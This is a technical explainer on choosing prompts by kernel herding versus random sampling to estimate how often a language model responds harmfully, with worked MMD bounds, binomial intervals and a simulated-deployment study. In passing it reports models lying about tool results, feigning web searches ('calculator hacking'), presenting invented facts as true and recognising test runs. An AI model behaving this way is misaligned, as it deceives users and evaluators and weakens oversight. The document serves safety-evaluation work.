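# Kernel herding versus random sampling for estimating how often a language model behaves harmfully

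## Harm rates, kernels and representative samples

Kernel herding is a method for picking a small set of items to represent a larger collection. It adds items one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the set most closely match the whole collection, and it requires only a score for how similar any two items are. Chen, Welling and Smola proposed it in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2010) as a way to make each sample more informative than a random draw, which matters most when each sample takes a lot of resources to evaluate.

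To measure how often a language model (the AI system behind a chatbot) behaves harmfully, an evaluator would ideally test it on everything its users will ever ask. In practice, the evaluator can test it on perhaps a few hundred questions, usually drawn at random. Kernel herding instead selects questions that together resemble the full range more closely than a random draw would. Whether this gives a more accurate rate depends on which questions get harmful answers, and especially on whether similar questions tend to get similarly harmful answers.

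### The harm rate and what it costs to measure

A prompt is the text a model responds to, which may be a single question or a long conversation. The prompt distribution gives the probability of each prompt in the setting the evaluator cares about. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) sampled user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Few evaluators have access to such traffic. Most test n prompts from a pool, a finite set of N prompts that stands in for the prompt distribution.

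A judge then decides whether each response is harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, a second language model with written instructions. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. Each prompt x therefore has a harm probability q(x), the probability that the judge labels the model's response to x harmful. If the model and judge are both deterministic, q(x) is 0 or 1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability and reports that it is small but above zero for many prompts, often below 0.01, even where nearly every response is a refusal.

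The harm rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompt distribution. For a pool in which every prompt counts equally, that is

p = (1/N) Σ q(x), summed over all N prompts.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for more efficient evaluation, defines its target in the same way, as the average of a score function over a test distribution. Such averages can be very small; one misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies after release.

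"Harmful" here means harmful according to the judge, and judges disagree. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judge models from different companies scored 250 responses for unsafe compliance. They agreed on 95.2% of the responses, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.67. This gap is expected when most responses are safe, because the judges agree easily on the safe majority and less well on the potentially harmful responses. Agreement between the main judge and a human annotator was better, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses. Choosing prompts carefully doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. At best, it brings the estimate closer to the rate that the same judge would give if it scored responses to every prompt in the pool.

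Every tested prompt requires at least one response and one verdict. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for some of the more expensive tests, in which models work through long tasks as agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of such agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000. Judging can also be expensive. On a benchmark that asks agents to replicate research papers, grading one paper costs $66 with a small judge model and about $830 with a larger one. Human raters catch some things that automated judges miss, such as sarcasm, but *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, lists cost and inconsistency as their main drawbacks. Testing time is also limited. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers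 say they now get days with a model before release, when they used to get weeks.

Choosing prompts carefully is most worthwhile for long agent tasks, expensive judges and human raters. When questions and answers are short and the judge is cheap, each test costs so little that an evaluator can simply test more prompts, so careful selection saves little.

### Random points and spread-out points

Random sampling requires only a fair draw. The evaluator doesn't need to know which prompts are similar, and the typical error with n prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however harmful behavior is distributed across them. But because each prompt is drawn independently, the sample covers the range of prompts unevenly. Hickernell, Kirk and Sorokin (2025) illustrate this in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* with 64 random points in a cube, which cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A random sample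 of prompts likewise tests nearly the same question several times and leaves some kinds of request untested.

Low-discrepancy points are placed deliberately to avoid both faults. The idea comes from quasi-Monte Carlo integration, which estimates the average of a function over a region from evenly spread points instead of random ones. In a six-dimensional test problem that Hickernell and colleagues work through, the estimation error with such points fell almost in proportion to 1/n, so a tenfold gain in accuracy took about ten times as many points, compared with a hundred times as many for random sampling.

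Prompts come with neither the smooth function nor the cube coordinates of that test problem. The evaluator also has to choose prompts from the pool and cannot place one wherever there is a gap. *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection* (Chen, Clément and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of selection problem, searching for small, well-spread subsets among as many as ten million candidate points. Applying this to prompts requires a measure of how near they are to each other, which a kernel provides.

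### Kernels, and a pool of eight prompts

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two prompts and meets two conditions. It is symmetric, so that k(x, y) = k(y, x), and it is positive definite: for any prompts x₁, …, xₘ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₘ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that the inequality guarantees that each prompt corresponds to a vector in some space, possibly one of infinite dimension, and that k(x, y) is the inner product of the vectors for x and y. The lengths of these vectors, and the angles and distances between them, can therefore be computed from k without writing the vectors down.

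A pool small enough to check by hand will make this concrete. It has eight prompts in three clusters. Cluster A contains four prompts (four requests about medicines, say), cluster B two and cluster C two. Each prompt has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to any other prompt in its cluster, and 0 to every prompt outside it. The average similarity of a prompt to the whole pool, counting itself, is then

- in A: (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.425
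- in B or C: (1 + 0.8 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 0.225.

A prompt from A is more typical of the pool because more of the pool resembles it. But typicality alone is a poor guide to choosing prompts, because an evaluator who tested the four most typical ones would test all of A and learn nothing about the other half of the pool.

A kernel also determines a set of functions, which mathematicians call its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. A function in this sense assigns a number to every prompt, as q does. The kernel's function space consists of the functions that one can build by adding up similarity profiles with weights,

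f(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, y),

together with the limits of such sums. The kernel norm ‖f‖ measures the size of a function in this space, and for a sum of this form its square is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

On a finite pool this reduces to matrix algebra. Let K be the N × N table of similarities. *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) shows that K completely determines the function space and its inner product. If K has an inverse, as it does for the eight prompts, every function on the pool belongs to the space, and ‖f‖² = fᵀK⁻¹f, where f is the list of the function's N values. Harm on such a pool therefore always belongs to the space, and the evaluator only needs to ask how large its norm is.

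Suppose that two of the eight prompts always produce harm and the other six never do, so that p = 0.25. If the harmful prompts are the two in cluster B, the kernel norm of q is √(2/1.8), about 1.05. If they are two of the four prompts in cluster A, the harm rate is the same but the norm is about 2.30, because prompts with similarity 0.8 now have opposite outcomes. Writing q as a weighted sum of similarity profiles therefore requires large weights that nearly cancel (about +2.6 on each harmful prompt and −2.4 on each of the two harmless prompts in A). People who work with kernels call a function smooth when its norm is small.

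### The error inequality

Let p̂ be the unweighted average of q over the n tested prompts. We can bound its distance from p in four steps.

1. The function space has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩ with a special property, the reproducing property: the value of a function at a prompt equals its inner product with that prompt's similarity profile, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩.
2. Averaging this over the pool gives p = ⟨q, μ⟩, where μ is the average of all N similarity profiles. The value of μ at a prompt is just that prompt's average similarity to the pool, so in the example it is 0.425 on A and 0.225 on B and C. Averaging over the tested prompts gives p̂ = ⟨q, μ̂⟩ in the same way, where μ̂ is the average of their n profiles.
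3. Subtracting, p − p̂ = ⟨q, μ − μ̂⟩.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Hence

|p − p̂| ≤ ‖q‖ × ‖μ − μ̂‖.

The distance ‖μ − μ̂‖ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of the tested prompts. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest difference between the two averages that any function of kernel norm 1 can produce, which explains the name. The definitions agree because Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality for a function that points along μ − μ̂. For the same reason, nobody can tighten the inequality without knowing more about q than its norm.

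Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives a formula that uses nothing but similarity scores:

MMD² = (average similarity within the pool) − 2 × (average similarity between tested prompts and pool) + (average similarity within the tested set).

The averages within a set include each prompt's similarity to itself. The middle term rewards typical prompts and the last penalises repetition, and testing all of A balances the two badly.

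In the eight-prompt pool, the average similarity within the pool is 0.325. Testing four prompts in proportion to the clusters, two from A and one each from B and C, gives an MMD² of 0.325 − 2 × 0.325 + 0.35 = 0.025, or an MMD of about 0.16. Some discrepancy remains because the two tested prompts from A resemble the other two without being identical to them. Testing all four prompts from A gives an MMD of 0.57. A random draw of four prompts without repeats can produce any of 70 sets. Only 24 match the cluster proportions, and the average MMD² over all 70 is 0.096, nearly four times that of a proportional set. Kernel herding and related methods are designed to get the low value every time, whereas random sampling gets it about a third of the time.

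How much that helps depends on the norm. If the harmful prompts are exactly the prompts in cluster B, the error bound for the proportional set is about 1.05 × 0.16 = 0.17. The actual error is zero, since one of the four tested prompts is harmful and p is one quarter. If the harmful prompts are instead two of the four in A, the bound rises to 0.36, and the actual error can reach 0.25 because the two prompts tested from A may both be harmful or both be harmless. A bound of 0.36 is too loose to serve as an error bar on a rate of 0.25, so the inequality is more useful for choosing which prompts to test.

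A plain average gets constant functions exactly right, so, as Hickernell and colleagues note, one may subtract any constant from q before taking the norm in the inequality, provided that the function space contains constants. The bound therefore depends on how much the harm rate varies across prompts, not on its overall level. The inequality also requires the evaluator to know q(x) at each tested prompt. A single response shows only whether the model behaved harmfully that time, and unless q(x) is 0 or 1, this adds random noise that no choice of prompts can remove.

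The MMD depends only on the kernel and the chosen prompts, so an evaluator can compute it before running the model. The norm of q, however, depends on the model's answers, which the evaluator is trying to learn. Hickernell and colleagues warn that computing this norm is usually impractical even for ordinary mathematical functions, so the inequality cannot be used to decide how many points are enough. A smaller MMD under a different kernel does not mean a better sample, because changing the kernel also changes the norm but does not change the actual error of a given set of prompts.

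## Fixing the rate to be estimated and the random baseline

The error inequality compares a sample with a pool, so the evaluator must first decide what the pool represents. The rate of harmful behavior is undefined until someone specifies the prompts, the conditions under which the model responds and what counts as one trial. The choice of trial alone can change the rate tenfold. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a single harmful reply, and conversations average ten replies, the rate is 1 in 1,000 per conversation but 1 in 10,000 per reply.

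### Prompts picked to provoke failure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two harassment rates for the same model that differ by a factor of about 300. GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy in 17.8% of its responses on a set of difficult conversations, and in an estimated 0.056% of its responses on conversations typical of recent use. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and states that error rates on it do not represent average traffic.

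Sets like this are good for finding weaknesses, but no fixed factor converts their failure rates into rates for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues list both rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. For harassment, the model failed on 21.0% of the difficult prompts and in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies after release. For graphic violence, the figures were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, so the ratio of the first rate to the second was nearly four times as large as for harassment. For help with non-violent crime, the model failed on none of the difficult prompts but in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies after release.

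Choosing prompts well from a pool of this kind does not help. In the eight-prompt pool, suppose again that both prompts in cluster B always produce harm and the other six never do. Suppose also that requests like those in B make up 1% of real use. The harm rate in real use is then 1%, but a sample that matches the pool perfectly, with an MMD of zero, takes a quarter of its prompts from B and gives an estimate of 25%.

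An evaluator who knew the 1% figure could weight the pool's prompts unequally before selecting any. This would correct for a pool with, say, too many medical questions, but not for prompts that were added because a model failed on them. A question about medicines that a model has already mishandled is more likely to elicit harmful behavior than other questions about medicines, and a kernel that compares the questions' wording cannot distinguish between them.

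### A simulated deployment

Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Each new model continued conversations that users had held with its predecessor, and a GPT-5 model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool results. After release, the researchers ran the same judge with the same instructions on real traffic and compared the forecast rates with the observed ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so even the observed rates cover only part of what users do.

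Most forecasts came within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate after release, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts were very close, such as the one for lying about tools, which was 198.2 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 206.8, although the previous model's rate had been 65.0.

Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simpler methods. One used prompts of the kind described above, which OpenAI had "deliberately created to be difficult". Where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. They did better at predicting the actual rates for GPT-5.4, once the researchers had fitted a curve relating past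 results on them to past rates in use, but the simulation was still more accurate for six of the nine behaviours they could compare.

The other method was to assume that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This was harder to beat. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average, partly because many of GPT-5.4's rates had barely changed. When an evaluator already has good figures for an earlier model, a new test is most informative about behaviours that have changed.

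The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because the researchers drew on about 200,000 conversations with the previous model, which would contain around 70 cases at the true rate.

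To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own users' conversations. The prompts then matched real use exactly, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, such as web tools that behaved differently. The environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21. The problem is greater for agents, whose actions depend on files and services that keep changing. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the responses of those files and services. Once that model had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a judge model could no longer tell real runs from simulated ones. OpenAI later used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with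 an earlier model.

Realistic prompts also help because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

### Pool error and subsampling error

Few evaluators will ever have 200,000 real conversations. For someone who tests n prompts from a pool, the total error has two parts:

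p̂ − p(use) = [p̂ − p(pool)] + [p(pool) − p(use)].

The first bracket is the subsampling error, which arises because the evaluator tests only some of the pool. The second is the pool error, which includes error from unrepresentative prompts and unrealistic test conditions. Kernel herding and kernel quadrature can reduce only the subsampling error.

Suppose the harm rate is 5% on the pool and 3% in real use, so the pool error is 2 percentage points. With 100 random prompts, the subsampling error is typically about 2.2 points (derived below), and the total error is typically √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3.0 points. A selection method that removed the subsampling error would still leave the 2-point pool error.

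Outside evaluators could realistically face pool errors of this relative size or larger. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Even private data goes out of date, because the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Defining a harm rate therefore requires specifying a date as well as a prompt distribution.

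### The standard error of a random sample

Random sampling is the baseline that any more elaborate method has to beat, and its error is easy to calculate. Suppose we draw a prompt at random and get one response from the model. Y is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

1. The average of Y over both the draw of the prompt and the randomness of the response is p.
2. Because Y is always 0 or 1, Y² = Y, so the average of Y² is also p.
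3. The variance of Y is the average of Y² minus the square of the average of Y, which is p − p² = p(1 − p).
4. The average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 5% and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.0475/100) = 0.0218, or 2.2 percentage points, which is nearly half the rate itself. With 400 prompts it would fall to 1.1 points.

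When harm is rare, an evaluator using random sampling needs many more prompts to reach the same relative error. For a standard error equal to a quarter of the rate, the evaluator needs about 300 prompts when the rate is 5%, but about 45,000 when it is 35.2 per 100,000.

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, works poorly when harms are few. With one harmful response in 100, it runs from about −0.95% to 2.95%, and a negative rate is impossible. The exact binomial interval avoids this by including only rates compatible with the observed count. Its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing at least that many harms is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing at most that many is 2.5%. For one harm in 100 the interval is 0.03% to 5.4%, and for five in 100 it is 1.6% to 11.3%. It extends further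 above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate when the estimate is close to zero.

### When no prompt produces harm

If none of the n responses is harmful, the estimated rate is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it, which would suggest perfect certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the rate could be without making this result surprising. The probability of no harm in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

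p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Zero harms in 100 prompts therefore leave a 95% upper limit of about 3%, and zero in 300 leave about 1%. (A two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side, which makes the limit about 3.7/n.)

A limit of 1% is far above most of the rates that Williams and colleagues measured. At the true rate of calculator hacking, 300 random prompts would produce no cases about 90% of the time, since (1 − 0.000352)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. An evaluator would need about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The most common of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4's traffic was presenting invented facts as true, which occurred in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies. Even at that rate, 300 random prompts would produce no case of it 38% of the time.

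Williams and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate which new kinds of misbehaviour their audit could have missed. They assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

A few hundred prompts can therefore measure harm in ordinary use only if that harm is fairly common. They work better for pools where a few percent of responses are harmful, such as collections of dangerous requests, as long as the evaluator reports the result as a rate for that pool. One way to measure rarer harms is to oversample the prompts most likely to elicit them, giving each prompt a known chance of selection.

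The 3/n rule also depends on random draws. If an evaluator selects 300 prompts by a fixed rule, the chance of seeing no harm depends on those prompts and no longer equals (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Even with random draws, the limit applies only to the pool and the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

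### How much the choice of prompts can save

The variance p(1 − p) has two sources, because prompts differ in how likely they are to produce harm and because the response to any one prompt is partly random. The law of total variance separates them:

p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + average of q(x)(1 − q(x)).

The first term is the variance of the harm probability across prompts. The second is response noise, the variance that remains when the same prompt is run repeatedly. We can check the formula by adding the two terms. The first equals the average of q² minus p², and the second equals p minus the average of q², so the averages of q² cancel and leave p − p². With one response to each of n prompts, dividing both terms by n gives the variance of the estimate.

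Two models with a harm rate of 5% can have entirely different sources of variance. One always responds harmfully to 5% of the prompts and never to the rest, so all of its variance comes from differences between prompts. The other has a 5% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, so all of its variance is response noise. A random sample of 100 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points in both cases. Better prompt selection could in principle remove all of this error for the first model but none of it for the second.

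The split could also be even, for example if about 9.5% of prompts produced harm slightly more than half the time and the others never did. Perfect selection would then halve the variance, reducing the standard error with 100 prompts from 2.2 to 1.5 points. Random sampling can match that with 200 prompts. The table shows the best that any choice of 100 prompts could achieve at a harm rate of 5%, with one response to each prompt.

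| Share of variance from response noise | Smallest standard error | Random prompts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 points | 400 |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 200 |
| 75% | 1.9 points | 133 |

Real selection methods fall short of this because they rely on an imperfect measure of similarity. The variation between prompts includes differences between two wordings of the same request that a kernel may treat as nearly identical. Even if careful selection shrinks the rest of the error in proportion to 1/n, the error from response noise shrinks only as 1/√n and eventually becomes the larger part.

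Herding normally picks each prompt once, so a fair comparison also requires drawing the random sample without repeats. Drawing n prompts this way from a pool of N multiplies the between-prompt part of the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1) and doesn't change the response noise. With 300 prompts from a pool of 1,000, a harm rate of 5%, and variance split evenly between the two sources, the standard error falls from 1.26 to 1.16 percentage points, even without a kernel.

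### Measuring response noise

The evaluator can easily estimate the split by running each prompt twice in a small pilot. The two verdicts on a prompt differ with probability 2q(x)(1 − q(x)), so half the share of prompts with different verdicts estimates the response noise. At a harm rate of 5%, the split is even if 4.75% of prompts get one harmful verdict and one harmless one. That is only about five prompts in a pilot of 100, which is enough for a rough estimate of the maximum savings.

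Existing evidence suggests that response noise is often substantial. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters), running each request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of requests did, because of small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

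A request counts as unstable if even one of its five labels differs, so these percentages are not shares of the variance. A change from refusal to partial help also may not matter to an evaluator who counts only full compliance. Instability varied widely by type of harm. For Llama 3.1 8B, which fully complied in 5.9% of its responses overall, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable by a stricter measure, while none of those about self-harm were. The ceiling on savings may therefore vary considerably by type of harm, and a pilot should cover the type that the evaluator wants to measure.

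*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used the same split on tests of mathematics and programming. When comparing two models on the same questions, Wang usually found more response noise than variation between questions. Such comparisons cancel out much of the difference in difficulty between questions, so the finding doesn't directly apply to the harm rate of a single model. On a test of code understanding, the split also depended on temperature. Response noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller part at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. An evaluator should therefore run the pilot at the temperature real users will get. Lowering it to reduce noise could change the harm rate itself.

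### Repeated responses to the same prompt

Averaging m responses to each prompt divides the variance from response noise by m but leaves the variance between prompts unchanged. With random sampling and a fixed total number of responses, it is therefore usually better to use more prompts than to repeat them. If the harm rate is 5% and the variance is split evenly between prompts and response noise, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points for 300 prompts with one response each and 1.78 for 100 prompts with three responses each. Repeats make more sense when a new prompt takes much more work to produce than a new response, as with agent tasks that someone has to build by hand, or when careful selection has already removed most of the error from variation between prompts.

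In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) vary the number of responses they sample per prompt. They represent the evaluator's initial belief about each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response as a Beta(a, b) distribution. After r harmful responses out of m, this becomes Beta(a + r, b + m − r), with a mean of (a + r)/(a + b + m). They then sample the next response from the prompt where they expect it to reduce uncertainty the most.

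Their rule is designed to count how many prompts exceed a chosen probability, not to estimate the average. On GAIA, a set of web research questions, it needed 40% to 67% fewer responses than equal allocation. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved nothing when counting the requests that the model refuses more than 95% of the time, because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time. With a threshold of 80% or lower, it saved at least 54%. A harm rate is an average, so the best allocation is different. The noise is smallest when the number of responses to each prompt is proportional to √(q(x)(1 − q(x))), so a prompt that produces harm half the time should get about five times as many responses as one that does so 1% of the time.

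The starting distribution matters a lot when harm is rare. Kher and colleagues use Beta(0.5, 0.5) for JailbreakBench, which treats a prompt as equally likely to lean towards harm or towards safety. Suppose an evaluator used it on 100 prompts, ran each prompt ten times and saw no harm in any of the 1,000 responses. The estimated harm probability would be 0.5/11, or 4.5%, for each prompt and for the average. The 3/n rule puts the average for these prompts below about 0.3%. An evaluator who expects little harm needs either a starting distribution that reflects this or a plain average of the verdicts with an exact interval.

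## Choosing a similarity measure and testing whether harm follows it

Careful prompt selection can remove only the error that comes from differences between prompts, and only if prompts that the kernel scores as similar also have similar harm probabilities. Researchers can choose a kernel without any responses from the model under test, but they need responses to check whether the kernel meets this condition. When harm is rare, the check can take more prompts than the evaluation itself.

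### Kernels for prompts

The simplest kernels compare wording. *Kernel methods in genomics and computational biology* describes the usual method for strings, which is to count certain features in each one and take the inner product of the counts. The features are often short substrings, and one variant also counts substrings that match except for a few letters. If the features are pairs of adjacent words, "How do I store bleach safely" has five, "How do I store bleach at home" has six, and they share four. The inner product is 4, and dividing it by √(5 × 6), so that every prompt has similarity 1 to itself, gives 0.73.

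Such a kernel requires only the text of the prompts. But thoroughly rewording a question can remove nearly every shared pair, while changing the one word that makes a request dangerous leaves most pairs in place. Kernels designed for other kinds of sequence can be even less suitable. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes one that decays exponentially with the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Adding a word at the start of a prompt shifts every later word by one position, so almost all positions then differ.

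Most evaluators would instead start from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings end up close together. If d is the distance between two prompts' embeddings, the Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/γ²),

where the bandwidth γ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Matérn kernels, which Kanagawa and colleagues also describe, have a bandwidth h and a second parameter for smoothness. The roughest of the commonly used ones is exp(−d/h), which drops more steeply than the Gaussian kernel at short distances. These kernels need an embedding model but no past test results. Two prompts are similar if they are about the same thing, which does not make them equally dangerous. A question about storing a chemical safely and one about misusing it may have very similar embeddings.

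An evaluator who has results from earlier models can adjust the embeddings to reflect them. In ProEval, Huang and colleagues pass the output of a fixed embedding model through a small neural network and apply a Matérn kernel to the result. They train the network to make the earlier models' results as probable as possible under the kernel. Two prompts then count as similar if earlier models tended to get similar results on prompts like them. The earlier results can come from prompts outside the current pool, so the method also works for a pool that nobody has tested.

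Score features ignore the text altogether. They require the results of N earlier models on every prompt in the pool. If yᵢ(x) is the result of model i on prompt x, and ȳ(x) is the average over the N models, the features of x are the N numbers

(yᵢ(x) − ȳ(x)) / √(N − 1).

The inner product of two prompts' features is the sample covariance of their results across models. Two prompts are similar if the same models failed on both, even if one is about medicines and the other about tax fraud. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this kernel usually gave smaller errors than the text-based kernels.

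Score features have a weakness when harm is rare. If no earlier model failed on a prompt, all its features are zero, and so is its similarity to every prompt, including itself. Under this kernel, testing that prompt provides no information. If most prompts in the pool have never produced harm, this applies to most of the pool, which may be where a new model's new failures occur. The features of each prompt also sum to zero, so 15 earlier models provide at most 14 independent directions, however large the pool is.

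Huang and colleagues group models by their results on other benchmarks and use only the earlier models in the same group as the model under test. If the group has fewer than three models, their method gives no estimate. Using dissimilar models could increase the error up to a hundredfold.

### Smoothness on a finite set of prompts

On a line or in a cube, smoothness describes how a function behaves over smaller and smaller distances. For example, a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel has derivatives of every order. Prompts don't form a continuum, because there is usually no prompt halfway between two wordings, and every pool has a smallest gap between distinct prompts.

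Gaussian and Matérn kernels are strictly positive definite on distinct embeddings, meaning that the sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is above zero unless every c is zero. The similarity table K then has an inverse, so, as in the eight-prompt pool, every pattern of harm belongs to the kernel's function space, even one that a coin toss decides, and only its norm matters. (Score features are an exception. Their K has no inverse in a large pool, so a new model's pattern of harm may lie outside the space, where the error inequality gives no bound at all.)

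Two similar prompts with opposite outcomes are enough to make the norm large. Suppose the model always responds harmfully to prompt x and never to prompt y, and their similarity is r.

1. The similarity table for the two prompts has rows (1, r) and (r, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −r) and (−r, 1), all divided by 1 − r².
2. Among all functions that take given values f on some prompts, the smallest squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f, where K covers just those prompts. Kanagawa and colleagues prove this by showing that any other such function has an extra component, which adds to the norm without changing those values.
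3. For f = (1, 0), this smallest squared norm is 1/(1 − r²).
4. The harm probability q takes the values 1 and 0 on these prompts, so ‖q‖² is at least 1/(1 − r²), whatever happens in the rest of the pool.

The minimum squared norm is 2.8 at a similarity r of 0.8, 10.3 at 0.95 and 50.3 at 0.99. The error inequality permits subtracting a constant from q, but this lowers the minimum only slightly, to 1/(2(1 − r)), which is 10 at 0.95 and 50 at 0.99.

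If the harm probabilities differ by Δ instead of by 1, the same argument gives a squared norm of at least Δ²/(2(1 − r)). For example, a difference of 0.1 between two prompts with similarity 0.95 requires a squared norm of only 0.1, so harm probabilities can have many small differences like this without requiring a large norm.

In the eight-prompt pool, the norm of q was 1.05 when both prompts in cluster B were harmful. If one prompt in B and one in C are harmful instead, the rate is still 25%, but B and C each contain two prompts with similarity 0.8 and opposite outcomes. Prompts in different clusters have similarity 0, so the squared norms for the two clusters add up to 2/(1 − 0.8²) = 5.56, and the norm of q rises to 2.36. For the proportional set of four prompts, whose MMD is 0.16, the error bound rises from 0.17 to 0.37.

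### Bandwidth and scale

The bandwidth determines the size of the penalty for a conflict between two similar prompts. Suppose that embeddings have length 1 and that the cosine similarity is 0.95 between two paraphrases and 0.2 between two unrelated prompts. The squared distances are then 0.1 and 1.6, and the Gaussian kernel gives the following values.

| Bandwidth γ | Similarity of paraphrases | Similarity of unrelated prompts | Squared norm forced by paraphrases with opposite outcomes |
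|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 45.5 |

With a very small bandwidth, every prompt resembles only itself. Any n distinct prompts from a pool of N then have a squared MMD of 1/n − 1/N, so the kernel gives no basis for choosing between sets of the same size. With a very large bandwidth, all prompts look alike and every set has an MMD near zero, but any pattern of harm that varies between prompts has a very large norm. An evaluator who chose the bandwidth with the smallest MMD would therefore pick the largest one available, even though the small MMD would not show that the harm estimate was accurate.

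A common default sets γ to the median distance between pairs of prompts. If most pairs are unrelated, as in a varied pool, this gives γ² = 1.6 in the example. Paraphrases then have a similarity of 0.94, and opposite outcomes require a squared norm of at least 8.5. The default depends mostly on how far apart unrelated prompts are, so it can greatly overstate how alike the outcomes of close prompts will be. A rougher kernel lets close prompts have different outcomes with a smaller norm. With exp(−d/h) and h = 1, paraphrases have a similarity of 0.73 and opposite outcomes require a squared norm of at least 2.1, although unrelated prompts still have a similarity of 0.28.

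Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant makes no practical difference. If every similarity is four times as large, every MMD doubles and every norm halves, so the error bound stays the same. Norms are therefore comparable between kernels only if both kernels give each prompt the same similarity to itself. But multiplying all the embeddings by a constant is equivalent to changing the bandwidth. Stretching some coordinates more than others changes how much each difference between prompts affects their similarity, and tuning the embeddings does this more flexibly.

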